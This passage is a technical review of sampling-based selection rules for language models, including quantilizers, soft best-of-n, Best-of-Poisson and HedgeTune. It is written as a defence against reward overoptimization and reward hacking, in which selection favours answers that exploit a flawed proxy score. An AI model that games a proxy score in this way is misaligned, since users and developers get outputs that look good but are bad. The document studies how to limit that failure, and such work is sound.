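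Moving a small amount of probability from a low-scoring answer to a high-scoring one raises the average score, and it incurs no penalty as long as the better answer is below the cap. Once that answer reaches the cap, each further unit of probability incurs a penalty of R, while the gain in score can never exceed R. The best policy therefore fills the highest-scoring answers exactly to the cap and stops. A penalty larger than R leads to the same policy. With a smaller penalty, exceeding the cap can be worthwhile for some answers, and the solution becomes more complicated.

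### What extra samples do

In best-of-n, drawing more samples makes the pool more likely to contain a good answer, but it also raises the cap on the density ratio, and with it the possible harm. The pooled rule uses M to set how strongly it selects, so N affects only how closely the pool matches the full distribution.

Theorem 5 makes this precise for win rates. Let ε be the average error the reward model makes in ranking random pairs of answers, which is roughly the share of pairs that it gets the wrong way round. Take any policy as the standard of comparison. Up to a constant factor, the pooled rule's regret, measured as its shortfall in win rate against that policy, is at most

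(the comparison policy's excess above M) + M × ε + 1/N.

The first term is the second half of the objective above without the factor R. It is zero if the comparison policy never makes an answer more than M times more likely, so the guarantee is strongest against policies within the same cap. The middle term is the harm that the reward model's errors can cause. It does not contain N, whereas in Sriraman and Block's corresponding bound for best-of-n this term grows with N. The last term is the loss from using a finite pool, which shrinks as the pool grows.

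In the worked example, ε is about 4%, so with M = 5 the middle term is about 20 percentage points. The actual loss is smaller, about 8 points. An exact random pick from the top fifth has a true win rate of 82% against a random answer, compared with 90% for the best policy with the same cap and 14% for best-of-100.

The difference becomes clearer as the pool grows.

| Answers drawn | Best-of-n: chance of an exploit | Best-of-n: average true reward | Top fifth: chance of an exploit | Top fifth: average true reward |
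|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.738 | 9.6% | 0.738 |
| 20 | 33.2% | 0.623 | 10.0% | 0.782 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 0.129 | 10.0% | 0.797 |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 0.000 | 10.0% | 0.801 |

A pool of 100 answers contains two exploits on average. Exploits almost always rank among the best 20, so a random pick from those 20 returns one 10% of the time. Best-of-100 returns an exploit whenever the pool contains one, which happens 87% of the time. Enlarging the pool beyond 100 answers adds little benefit.

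The pooled rule's distribution can differ from the exact one by more than the 1/N in total variation that Sriraman and Block state. Total variation is the largest gap in probability that the two give to any set of answers. With N = 100 and M = 5, the returned answer comes from outside the true top fifth about 8% of the time, because the cut-off varies from pool to pool. The 1/N term in Theorem 5, which concerns the win rate according to the proxy score, does hold. These outside answers lie just below the cut-off, so they lower that win rate by only about 0.4 percentage points.

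Because of the rounding up, adding one answer to the pool can also make the selection weaker. With M = 20, the best answer is always selected from a pool of 20, but one of the best two is selected at random from a pool of 21, so the average percentile drops from 0.952 to 0.932. The guarantee never gets worse as N grows, but the performance can, unless N is a multiple of M.

The 1/N term also applies only when the win rate is measured against the reference model's own answers. Developers often measure against another model instead, and for that case Sriraman and Block prove a weaker result. The finite-pool term becomes √(M/N), and the other two terms are multiplied by L, an upper bound on how many times likelier any answer is under the other model than under the reference model. The rate is slower because the other model's answers could all score close to the cut-off, where small shifts change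 the outcome of many comparisons.

The rule gives up capability whenever the reward model is more accurate than feared. Its average proxy percentile cannot exceed 1 − 1/(2M), or 0.90 for the top fifth, however many answers it draws. Best-of-100 reaches 0.99, and with a perfect reward model all of that would be real quality. Best-of-5 is a fairer comparison because it has the same limit on harm as a random pick from the top fifth. It reaches only 0.83, so the random pick gets more from the same reward model, but it requires drawing many more answers.

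### Whether anyone has tested it

The rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, though Sriraman and Block do not use the term or cite Taylor. Carey notes that Mishra and colleagues had already arrived at quantilization independently in 2017, as a way to stop a planning system from choosing plans that look good only because its model of the world is wrong.

Sriraman and Block's paper is purely theoretical, and no one appears to have published an experiment that runs this exact rule on a language model. They expect plain best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever developers can tune n. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thought a language-model quantilizer would be easy to build but perform too poorly to be useful.

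*Whether or Where?* (2026), by Gui, Shao and colleagues, comes closest to testing this rule. It compares the top eighth of scored answers with the average answer. The expected quality of a random pick from that top eighth is the group's average, which was worse than no selection in only six of the 65 pairings examined. This suggests that the rule would usually help, but not that it would beat best-of-n. A proper test would compare the two rules at their best settings on pools of thousands of answers, where best-of-n is known to fail on some tasks.

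### Discarding the very top scorers

If the worst exploits have the highest scores, it seems natural to discard the top-scoring answers too. A rule could discard the top 2% and pick at random from the next 18%. In the worked example, this rule never returns an exploit and raises the average true reward from 0.80 to 0.89.

The improvement depends entirely on knowing where the exploits are. The table shows how likely each of three rules is to return an exploit when the exploits lie in different places.

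| Location of the exploits | Top fifth | 80th to 98th percentile | Always the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 4% | 20% | 11% | 100% |
| 90th to 92nd percentile | 10% | 11% | 0% |

The trimmed rule does slightly worse than the plain one in the last row because it spreads the same total probability over fewer answers. This raises the maximum density ratio from 5 to 1/0.18, or about 5.6, which weakens the cost bound. A designer could restore the bound by widening the range to the 78th through 98th percentiles, but the average proxy score would then be lower than for the top fifth, with no better guarantee. This follows from Taylor's optimality result. When nothing is known about the costs, there is no reason to think the discarded answers are worse than their replacements.

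In a finite pool of 100 answers, the rule would discard the two highest-scoring and pick from the next 18. But the number of exploits varies from pool to pool, and when there are three or more, at least one remains among the 18. The overall chance of returning an exploit is therefore 3% instead of zero.

In the comments on *Explained simply quantilizers*, one reader suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile. Another replied that this range would probably contain bad actions too. Both could be right for different reward models, depending on whether, and how much, the average true reward falls near the top of the ranking.

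A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, studied variants of the quantilizer in 2023. Its *AISC team report* notes that with well-calibrated beliefs about the true goal, maximizing expected utility is always optimal. For a developer who knows the average true reward at every percentile, that means always returning the answer at the best percentile rather than picking at random. In the worked example, the best percentile is just below the 98th, where the true reward is almost 0.98. But if the exploits begin at the 96th percentile instead, as in the last column of the table, a developer who always takes the 97.5th gets only exploits.

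Trimming falls between these two cases. It makes sense when a developer has checked enough high-scoring answers to know that quality drops near the top, but not enough to know exactly where. Such checks take a lot of labelling, because the top 2% of 1,000 random answers is only 20, and the drop may begin at a different percentile for each kind of prompt.

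## Soft best-of-n: a lottery weighted by score

A random pick from the top fifth gives the best answer the same chance as the one just above the cut-off. Soft best-of-n uses the scores themselves to set the odds of a lottery among all the answers in the pool. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* sets out the rule: draw n answers from the reference distribution, compute their proxy scores, and return answer i with probability

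exp(sᵢ/T) / [exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(sₙ/T)],

where sᵢ is the answer's proxy score and T is the temperature. For a pool of four answers, the chances are as follows.

| Proxy score | T = 0.05 | T = 0.2 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88% | 57% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 34% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 8% | 22% |
| 0.1 | under 0.001% | 1% | 15% |

At T = 0.2, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 1.65 times as likely to be chosen. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-n, which always chooses the top scorer. At very high T, every answer has the same chance, so the rule amounts to a single draw from the reference distribution, however large the pool.

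Soft best-of-n depends only on the gaps between scores. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing T by ten, so a temperature means little without the scale of the scores. Best-of-n and top-quantile selection use only the ranking, which makes them less sensitive to absurdly high scores. If a fifth answer joins the pool above with an inflated score of 3, soft best-of-n at T = 0.2 returns it more than 99.9% of the time, while a random pick from the best two answers would return it half the time.

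### Why the lottery approximates exponential weights

The chance that soft best-of-n returns a given answer y with score s is exactly

(reference probability of y) × exp(s/T) × E[1/A],

where A is the average of exp(score/T) over a pool that contains y and n − 1 random draws. As the pool grows, A settles down to its average over the whole reference distribution, which is the same for every y. What remains is the reference probability times exp(s/T), rescaled to sum to 1. These are the exponential weights, the best rule under a KL penalty. Statisticians know the method as self-normalized importance sampling.

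The main theorem of *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* limits the error for a finite pool. The KL divergence of the exponentially weighted distribution from the one that soft best-of-n produces is at most

log(1 + χ²/n),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the exponentially weighted distribution and the reference distribution. The proof uses Jensen's inequality twice. The average of 1/A is at least 1 divided by the average of A, which gives a lower limit on the chance of each answer. If w is an answer's density ratio under exponential weights, its ideal probability is then at most 1 + (w − 1)/n times its actual one. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio and applying Jensen's inequality again gives the bound, because the average of w under exponential weights is 1 + χ².

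For scores between 0 and 1, χ² is at most sinh²(1/(2T)), a bound that grows rapidly as T falls. The table shows how many answers are enough to guarantee a KL divergence of at most 0.1, first for the worst possible scores and then for scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Temperature | Answers needed, worst case | Answers needed, evenly spread scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 366 | 16 |
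| 0.1 | about 55,000 | about 40 |
| 0.05 | about 1.2 billion | about 90 |

In the worst case at T = 0.1, one answer in 22,000 scores 1 and all the others score 0. Exponential weights would return that answer half the time, but a pool of 100 contains it less than 0.5% of the time, so no lottery over the pool can return it more often than that. When high scores are common, as in the last column, the guarantee weakens much more slowly.

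The paper also claims that the 1/n rate cannot be improved, but its two-outcome example contradicts this. With two equally likely outputs scoring 0 and 1, and T = 1, the exact KL divergence is 0.030 for two draws, 0.0066 for four and 0.0015 for eight. Each doubling of n cuts the divergence by more than a factor of four, so 1/n is only an upper limit.

### An example where best-of-n wastes its drift

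Best-of-n can have a much lower average proxy score than exponential weights at the same KL divergence. The same paper gives the example of a model with three possible outputs, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820.

| Rule | KL from the reference distribution | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.08 | 0.145 |
| Soft best-of-10, T = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.173 |
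| Best-of-4 | 0.42 | 0.239 |
| Exponential weights, T = 0.336 | 0.42 | 0.318 |

Best-of-4 uses only the ranking, so it raises the middle output's chance from 20% to 50% even though that output scores little more than the worst one. Exponential weights raise the best output's chance from 5% to 34% and leave the middle one's almost unchanged. Soft best-of-10 reaches nearly the highest score possible at its KL divergence, but it draws five times as many answers as best-of-2. Plain best-of-n comes close to the highest score possible at its KL divergence only when n is around 50, and by then it nearly always returns the top output. All these gains are in proxy score, so they matter only to the extent that gaps in the score reflect real differences in quality.

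### What happens as the pool grows

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that soft best-of-n never has a higher KL divergence from the reference distribution than exponential weights at the same temperature, however many samples are drawn. They also show how to use only the lottery chances to estimate an upper limit on soft best-of-n's KL divergence, by subtracting the entropy of the chances from log n and averaging the result over many pools. For the four-answer pool above, at T = 0.2, the subtraction gives 0.45. The average can exceed the KL divergence of exponential weights by at most log 2, or about 0.69.

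The limit on density ratios is much looser. For scores between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by at most n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−1/T)), which never exceeds n or exp(1/T). The value of exp(1/T) is 148 at T = 0.2 and about 22,000 at T = 0.1. A random pick from the top fifth multiplies an answer's probability by at most 5, whatever the scores, so soft best-of-n protects far less against rare disasters unless the temperature is high.

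In the worked example with exploits in the top 2%, the proxy score is the percentile, and a very large pool gives these results.

| Temperature | Average proxy percentile | Chance of an exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 3.1% | 0.551 |
| 0.2 | 0.807 | 9.6% | 0.712 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 18.1% | 0.721 |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 33.0% | 0.623 |
| 0.02 | 0.980 | 63.2% | 0.353 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.73, near T = 0.13. This is slightly below the 0.74 of best-of-7 and well below the 0.80 of a random pick from the top fifth. Overoptimization is therefore still possible with softening here, and developers have to tune T against the true reward instead of n. But once they have found a good temperature, they can safely enlarge the pool, which best-of-n does not allow.

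### Choosing whole answers or parts

Long answers make any sampling rule inefficient, because their good and bad parts tend to average out. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses an idealized answer made of m independent parts and scored by the average of its parts' scores. To raise that average by a fixed amount, best-of-n needs a number of complete answers that grows exponentially with m.

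Suppose an answer has 20 parts, each good half the time. A single complete answer has 10 good parts on average, and the best of four has about 12. If the system instead draws four drafts of each part and keeps the best, it generates the same amount of text but gets almost 19 good parts on average. Only one complete answer in 50,000 has 19 or more good parts.

In the lottery, too, exponentially weighting whole answers at temperature T is equivalent to weighting each part by its own score at temperature m × T, but approximating the whole-answer version with a finite pool can take far more samples. If the parts are independent, 1 + χ² for the whole answer is the product of the parts' values of 1 + χ². With 20 parts that each have a χ² of 0.5, the whole answer's χ² is about 3,300. Keeping the total KL error below 0.1 then takes up to 33,000 complete answers, or up to 100 drafts of each part.

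This efficiency makes selection less safe. Choosing among four complete answers can make an answer at most four times as likely, while choosing among four drafts at each of 20 steps can make it up to 4²⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely. In the example, the answer with 20 good parts becomes nearly 290,000 times as likely. That is good if the score is right, but an exploit built from 20 overrated parts would gain just as much. Part-by-part selection also needs a reward model that can judge unfinished answers, and in real text the parts aren't independent and their scores don't simply add up.

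### Faster versions of the lottery

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, apply soft best-of-n to the steps of a reasoning model and save time by letting a small model write the drafts. Since the aim is to imitate a large model, each draft's score needs a correction. The adjusted score is

s + T × log(large model's probability of the draft / small model's probability).

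Once divided by T and exponentiated, the correction multiplies each draft's weight by the ratio of the two probabilities, which undoes the small model's bias. The large model can compute its probability for an existing draft in one pass, which is much faster than writing a draft. If the winning draft's adjusted score is too low, the system discards the drafts and runs soft best-of-n with the large model.

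Geuter and colleagues tested pairs of Qwen models on mathematics and science questions, such as a 1.5-billion-parameter model drafting for a 7-billion-parameter one. The method was more accurate than soft best-of-n with the small model alone, sometimes beat soft best-of-n with the large one, and cut the total time by up to 28%. The supporting theorem requires unrealistically large pools of drafts at low temperature. With scores between 0 and 1 and T = 0.2, guaranteeing a KL error of 0.1 takes about 210,000 drafts per step, even if the two models are identical. The theorem also leaves out the fallback to the large model, which they added because it improved results.

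Changing the lottery speeds up convergence. Soft best-of-n is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each answer's s/T and returning the answer with the highest total. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) uses exponential noise instead, which exceeds any positive x with probability exp(−x). An answer's total therefore exceeds s_max/T, the highest possible value of s/T, with probability exp((s − s_max)/T), which is proportional to its exponential weight. Whenever at least one total in the pool exceeds s_max/T, the winner follows the exponentially weighted distribution exactly. The chance that none does shrinks exponentially with n.

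In the three-output example with T = 0.5 and ten draws, this happens 95% of the time. The average score is 0.198, compared with 0.173 for ordinary soft best-of-n and 0.206 for exact exponential weights. When Liu and colleagues used the new lottery in the small-model method, it cut the estimated computation by 14% to 39% with one family of models and by up to 45% with another, with comparable accuracy. They caution that reaching the target faster may worsen overoptimization if the proxy score is wrong. For the same pool and temperature, exponential noise never gives a lower average proxy score than Gumbel noise.

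### Regret bounds with an imperfect score

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study when softening helps. They measure regret against a policy that always returns the truly best answer. For proxy scores and true rewards between 0 and R, they prove that the regret of soft best-of-n is at most

√ε_T × (√C_proxy + √C_true) + 2R × √(½ log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)) + T × log C_true.

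C_true is 1 divided by the reference probability of drawing a truly best answer, and C_proxy is the same for an answer with the highest proxy score. Each is large when such answers are rare. The error term is ε_T = T × log E_ref[exp(e²/T)], where e is the gap between an answer's proxy score and its true reward. At high temperature, ε_T is close to the mean squared error. As T falls towards zero, ε_T rises to the largest squared error of any answer.

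The first part of the bound is the damage from a faulty score, the middle part is the cost of a finite pool, and the last is the price of sometimes returning lower-scoring answers. For best-of-n, the last part vanishes but the first contains ε₀, the worst-case error. The middle part is the same for both rules. Softening thus gives a tighter bound if

T × log C_true ≤ (√ε₀ − √ε_T) × (√C_proxy + √C_true).

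The condition printed in the paper omits the square roots on the two errors, although the paper's bounds require them. Softening has the better guarantee when the reward model's worst error is much larger than its typical error and the temperature is low enough to keep the loss from softening small. With a perfect reward model, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so best-of-n has the better bound.

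A tighter upper bound on regret does not prove better performance, however. Suppose 5% of answers have a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0.5. The reward model scores them all correctly, except for 1% of answers that deserve 0.5 but get 0. With a large pool, best-of-n still always returns one of the best answers, so it has no regret. Soft best-of-n at T = 0.2 returns one only 39% of the time and has a regret of 0.30. Yet its bound is 1.2, compared with 4.5 for best-of-n. Both bounds also exceed 0.5, the largest regret possible here. The bounds are misleading because they use squared errors, which are the same whether an answer is underrated or overrated by a given amount.

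Aminian and colleagues also ran an experiment in which OLMo 2, a language model with one billion parameters, answered prompts from AttaQ, a collection of questions meant to provoke harmful replies. They selected answers with either a strong reward model of 8 billion parameters or a weaker one of 7 billion, and GPT-4o graded the results for harmlessness from 0 to 2. With the weak reward model, the grades fell when n was large, and softening reduced the decline. The paper shows these results as curves without listing the grades, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The grader's instructions were also inconsistent, defining a scale from 0 to 2 but ending with a request for 1, 2 or 3.

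### Tests from 2026

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer numbers from a robotics experiment. At each decision, a robot policy proposed 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicted the outcome of each and scored it for safety and progress. The team deliberately added errors to the simulator, then measured how often the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule. Each figure for the two selection rules comes from 600 episodes, ten for each of 60 tasks.

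| Error in the scoring simulator | No selection | Best-of-75 | Soft best-of-75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 43.8% | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 43.8% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 43.8% | 44.5% | 45.8% |

The soft results use the temperatures the researchers highlight, which differ by row: one sixteenth, one eighth and one half of the typical spread in scores. A temperature of twice the spread lost most of the gain. Each figure is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, and the temperatures were chosen after the results were known, so the advantage over best-of-75 is suggestive at best.

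It may not come entirely from resisting the simulator's errors either. Best-of-75 with an error-free simulator reached only 49.8%, less than soft selection reached with a faulty simulator in the first two rows. The score covers only the next five control steps, so even an accurate simulator is an imperfect guide to finishing the task.

Randomness hurt performance on mathematics problems. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) scored each answer by combining the probabilities that four small language models gave it. They fitted each model's weight in the score on 200 GSM8K problems with known solutions, then tested on 1,119 others with pools of 20 to 200 answers. They compared a softmax lottery over the combined score with taking the top scorer.

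| Model that wrote the answers | One random answer | Lottery | Top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2 | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5 | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Taking the top scorer was more accurate on average than the lottery for all four models, by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points. The fitting had already reduced the influence of unreliable models on the score, so the lottery had less to protect against and mostly lost correct answers.

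## Hedging: how many samples to draw, and when to stop

Every selection rule so far has a setting that controls how strongly it selects. In the worked example, the best settings are seven samples for best-of-n, a temperature near 0.13 for soft best-of-n and a fraction near one fifth for top-quantile selection. Selecting more strongly than this makes the results worse because the score is flawed. Khalaf and colleagues call the point where this begins the hacking threshold, and their paper is mostly about how to find it.

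The hacking threshold applies to any selection rule with a single setting that, when raised, increases both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. Above the threshold, the average true reward is lower than at the threshold, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Hedging means keeping the setting at or below an estimate of this threshold. For best-of-n, guessing too low does less harm than guessing too high, since a smaller n also saves computing time.

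### How often the true reward can turn

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem states that as the setting rises, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. They assume that:

- no two answers have the same proxy score, so percentiles can replace the scores;
- for any two settings, the ratio of the stronger rule's density to the weaker rule's rises with the percentile u;
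- the relative change in density from a small increase in the setting also rises with u;
- the true reward is bounded.

Best-of-n meets the theorem's conditions on the selection rule, but soft best-of-n with a finite pool is not guaranteed to. The theorem allows four regimes, which Khalaf and colleagues distinguish by whether the true reward rises or falls with the score at each end of the ranking.

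| Regime | Among the lowest scorers | Among the highest scorers | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises or is flat | Rises or is flat | True reward keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls or is flat | Falls or is flat | Falls from the start |

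The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 80th percentiles and between the 99th and 99.99th, and zero everywhere else. This meets all the assumptions, yet the average true reward of best-of-n changes direction three times as n grows. It rises from 0.31 at n = 1 to 0.42 at n = 3, drops to 0.17 at n = 15, and climbs to 0.95 near n = 460. After that it only falls. The proof relies on a theorem that counts sign changes in a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with the setting.

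A weaker version does hold. With Q(u) for the average true reward at percentile u, as before, the slope of the best-of-n curve is

V′(n) = ∫₀¹ Q′(u) × (−log u) × uⁿ du,

and the sign-counting theorem does apply to this form. The curve therefore cannot turn more often than Q itself does. In the worked example Q turns once, at the 98th percentile, so best-of-n has a single peak.

The test in the table is unreliable too. In the worked example, the true reward rises among the lowest scorers and stays at zero among the top 2%. The table classifies this as monotonic improvement, but the true reward falls from n = 8 onward. A developer needs to know how the true reward changes across the whole range of scores, not only at the two ends.

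### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two settings to tune, the pool size and the temperature. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson as a substitute with only one. The rule draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, generates that many answers plus one, and returns the highest scorer. The extra answer keeps the pool from being empty. With μ = 9, the rule generates 10 answers on average, and between 4 and 16 about 97% of the time.

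The winner's percentile is below u only if the guaranteed answer and all the others are below u. This has probability u × exp(−μ(1 − u)), and differentiating gives the density

(μu + 1) × exp(μ(u − 1)).

The density is highest at u = 1, where it equals μ + 1, the average number of draws. Best-of-Poisson therefore caps the density ratio at that average, just as best-of-n caps it at n. It also satisfies the weaker version of the theorem.

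Best-of-Poisson randomizes the number of samples to imitate exponential weights, the best rule under a KL penalty. Khalaf and colleagues compared the two numerically, using percentiles as the scores and tuning both rules to the same average percentile. They report that Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than that of exponential weights. Evaluating their formula gives a smaller maximum gap of about 0.0007.

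However, plain best-of-n is nearly as close to the ideal. Its KL divergence exceeds the ideal by at most about 0.023, at n = 3, and by only 0.009 at n = 7. Best-of-Poisson's more useful feature is that μ can take any positive value, which allows selection weaker than best-of-2. Its close match to the ideal also holds only for weights that are exponential in the percentile. Weights based on raw scores can look quite different if the scores are unevenly spread, and Best-of-Poisson cannot reproduce them because it uses only the ranking.

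In the worked example, the best μ is about 6.3, which gives 7.3 draws on average. The average true reward is then 0.732, slightly below the 0.744 of best-of-7.

### HedgeTune

HedgeTune is Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the threshold. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, but no access to the language model. For best-of-n, it works as follows.

1. Replace each answer's proxy score with its percentile u in the sample.
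2. For a trial value of n, give each answer the weight (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹. This is the rate at which the density at u changes as n rises. It is negative for low percentiles, which lose probability, and positive for high ones, which gain it.
3. Multiply each answer's true reward by its weight and add up the results. A positive total means that a larger n would still help, and a negative total means that n is already too large.
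4. Search for the n at which the total is zero, for example by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
5. Round to the nearest whole number.

The same procedure works for Best-of-Poisson, with weights derived from its own density. For soft best-of-n, the true reward and the percentile must have zero covariance under the lottery, averaged over many pools. Khalaf and colleagues found this case much harder to solve because standard density estimates made the search numerically unstable.

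In the worked example, the total in step 3 becomes an integral from 0 to 0.98, and setting it to zero gives

n(n + 1) = 1 / (−log 0.98) ≈ 49.5.

The solution is n ≈ 6.55, which rounds to 7, and best-of-7 has an average true reward of 0.744. The peak is broad, so any n from 4 to 10 gives at least 0.72. More generally, if a small fraction δ of answers are exploits at the very top of the ranking, the threshold is close to 1/√δ, so making exploits a hundred times rarer raises it only about tenfold.

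### How many true rewards it takes

HedgeTune's main weakness is that it needs true rewards, which the developer lacks. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the calibration happens only once. They suggest getting the true rewards from a language model judge, or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. But if that judge overrates the same answers as the proxy does, HedgeTune will set the threshold too high.

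The worked example shows how many labels might be enough. With 100 random answers, there is a 13% chance that none is an exploit. In that case, HedgeTune finds no turning point and recommends drawing as many samples as possible, which is the worst possible choice. With 1,000 labelled answers, its recommendation nearly always falls between 5 and 9 samples, and the loss in true reward is less than 0.01.

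Instead of using HedgeTune, a developer could use the same labeled sample to calculate the average true reward for every n and choose the n with the highest average. This takes little computing and doesn't assume that the average has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues note that when developers have preference data but no gold reward model, an ordinary search over settings can find a good one.

### Two experiments

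The first experiment used deliberately corrupted scores. A 1.4-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and a reward model's scores for them served as the true rewards. The proxy scores matched the true rewards except among the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries, where Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relationship so that better summaries got lower proxy scores. They counted a selection as a success if the chosen summary's true reward was at least 10% higher than a random summary's.

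The success rate of best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson rose and then fell with more samples, and HedgeTune located the peaks. Even with only the top 5% corrupted, soft best-of-n at its best temperature did about 10% better than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onward. This comparison favours hedging because soft best-of-n was tuned while best-of-n drew too many samples, so it does not show that soft best-of-n beats best-of-n at its best n.

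The second experiment used proxies with more natural errors. Khalaf and colleagues trained small Pythia reward models on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. To imitate disagreement between human labellers, they added 25% random noise to the labels in half the runs. They trained each version four times, for 32 proxies in all.

Overoptimization was worse with noisy labels and with fewer training comparisons. Where it occurred, soft best-of-n at a well-chosen temperature matched the peak true reward of the other two rules, then stayed almost flat as n grew. It therefore protected against drawing too many answers but did not raise the peak. In a few runs, the true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n, so stopping early would have missed that gain.

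The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of the gains. It also reports no test of whether settings tuned on some prompts work on others.

### One setting for many prompts

That missing test matters because a developer normally chooses one n for a whole service, but the threshold can differ between prompts. Suppose half of all prompts follow the worked example, with exploits in the top 2% of answers. The other half are harder, and their exploits fill the top 20%.

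| Setting | Easier prompts | Harder prompts | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.480 | 0.320 | 0.400 |
| Best-of-3 for all | 0.692 | 0.307 | 0.499 |
| Best-of-7 for all | 0.744 | 0.147 | 0.446 |
| Best n for each kind (7 and 2) | 0.744 | 0.341 | 0.543 |

The best single setting for both easier and harder prompts is n = 3. It recovers about 70% of the gain from separate settings, but the harder prompts do slightly worse than with no selection. Calibrating on the easier prompts alone would cut the true reward on the harder ones by more than half. If a developer can sort prompts by difficulty, separate thresholds would help, but each group would need its own labelled answers.

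### How much hedging adds to best-of-n

*From Curiosity to Caution*, which proposes penalizing unfamiliar answers instead, criticizes the approach of Khalaf and colleagues for showing limited improvement over standard best-of-n. It suggests this is because best-of-n is already close to a KL-penalized rule, since its KL divergence is at most log n and so stays small unless n grows exponentially. The criticism appears in the related-work section, without an experiment comparing the methods.

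The criticism looks right for Best-of-Poisson, which is nearly indistinguishable from best-of-n in KL divergence and does slightly worse in the worked example. But the criticism isn't an argument against choosing n carefully. The same paper measured best-of-n on three sets of reasoning problems with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, for n up to 512.

| Task | Accuracy at the best n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
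|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Stopping at the best n would have gained 3 to 16 percentage points over using all 512 samples. These peaks were found using the correct answers, so a developer would probably gain somewhat less. Even with a perfectly placed threshold, hedged best-of-n can't beat the peaks in the left-hand column. Exceeding them requires a different rule or a better score.

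### Stopping by the scores alone

For many tasks, nobody has true rewards to calibrate with. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimization turns harmful, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. They are concerned mainly with training, but a developer who must choose n without true rewards faces the same problem. Any method for making that choice has to rely on an assumption in place of the missing rewards.

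Yano and colleagues assume that the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. The highest of n such scores is roughly m + σ√(2 log n), where m is the mean and σ the standard deviation. When wrong answers have the lower mean but the wider spread, setting the two maxima equal gives

n* = exp[(m_c − m_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. The result is extremely sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 1 and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1, then n* is about 23 when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.4. At 1.3 it is about 260, and at 1.2 about 270,000. Yano and colleagues also caution that n* marks where the maxima cross, not where accuracy peaks. By that point accuracy may already have dropped.

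Their stopping rule applies this formula to each problem as the answers come in. It fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other distribution has the wider spread, the rule computes n* and stops once there are at least that many answers. It never stops before 32 answers, because the approximation is poor for small pools. When it stops, it returns the highest-scoring answer.

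Yano and colleagues tested the rule on their 2,878 problem-model pairs. The table shows accuracy for a planned budget of 8,192 answers. The hacked problems are those on which they found best-of-n suffered from reward hacking.

| Reward model | All problems, full budget | All problems, early stopping | Hacked problems, full budget | Hacked problems, early stopping | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
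| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

Early stopping reduced the number of answers generated by a fifth to a third, with almost no loss in overall accuracy. It was much less effective against overoptimization. On the hacked problems, plain best-of-32 got between 16% and 25% right with these reward models, so early stopping recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by drawing more answers. A fixed limit of 32 would have been better for those problems but worse overall, because accuracy on the full set was still rising slowly at 8,192 answers.

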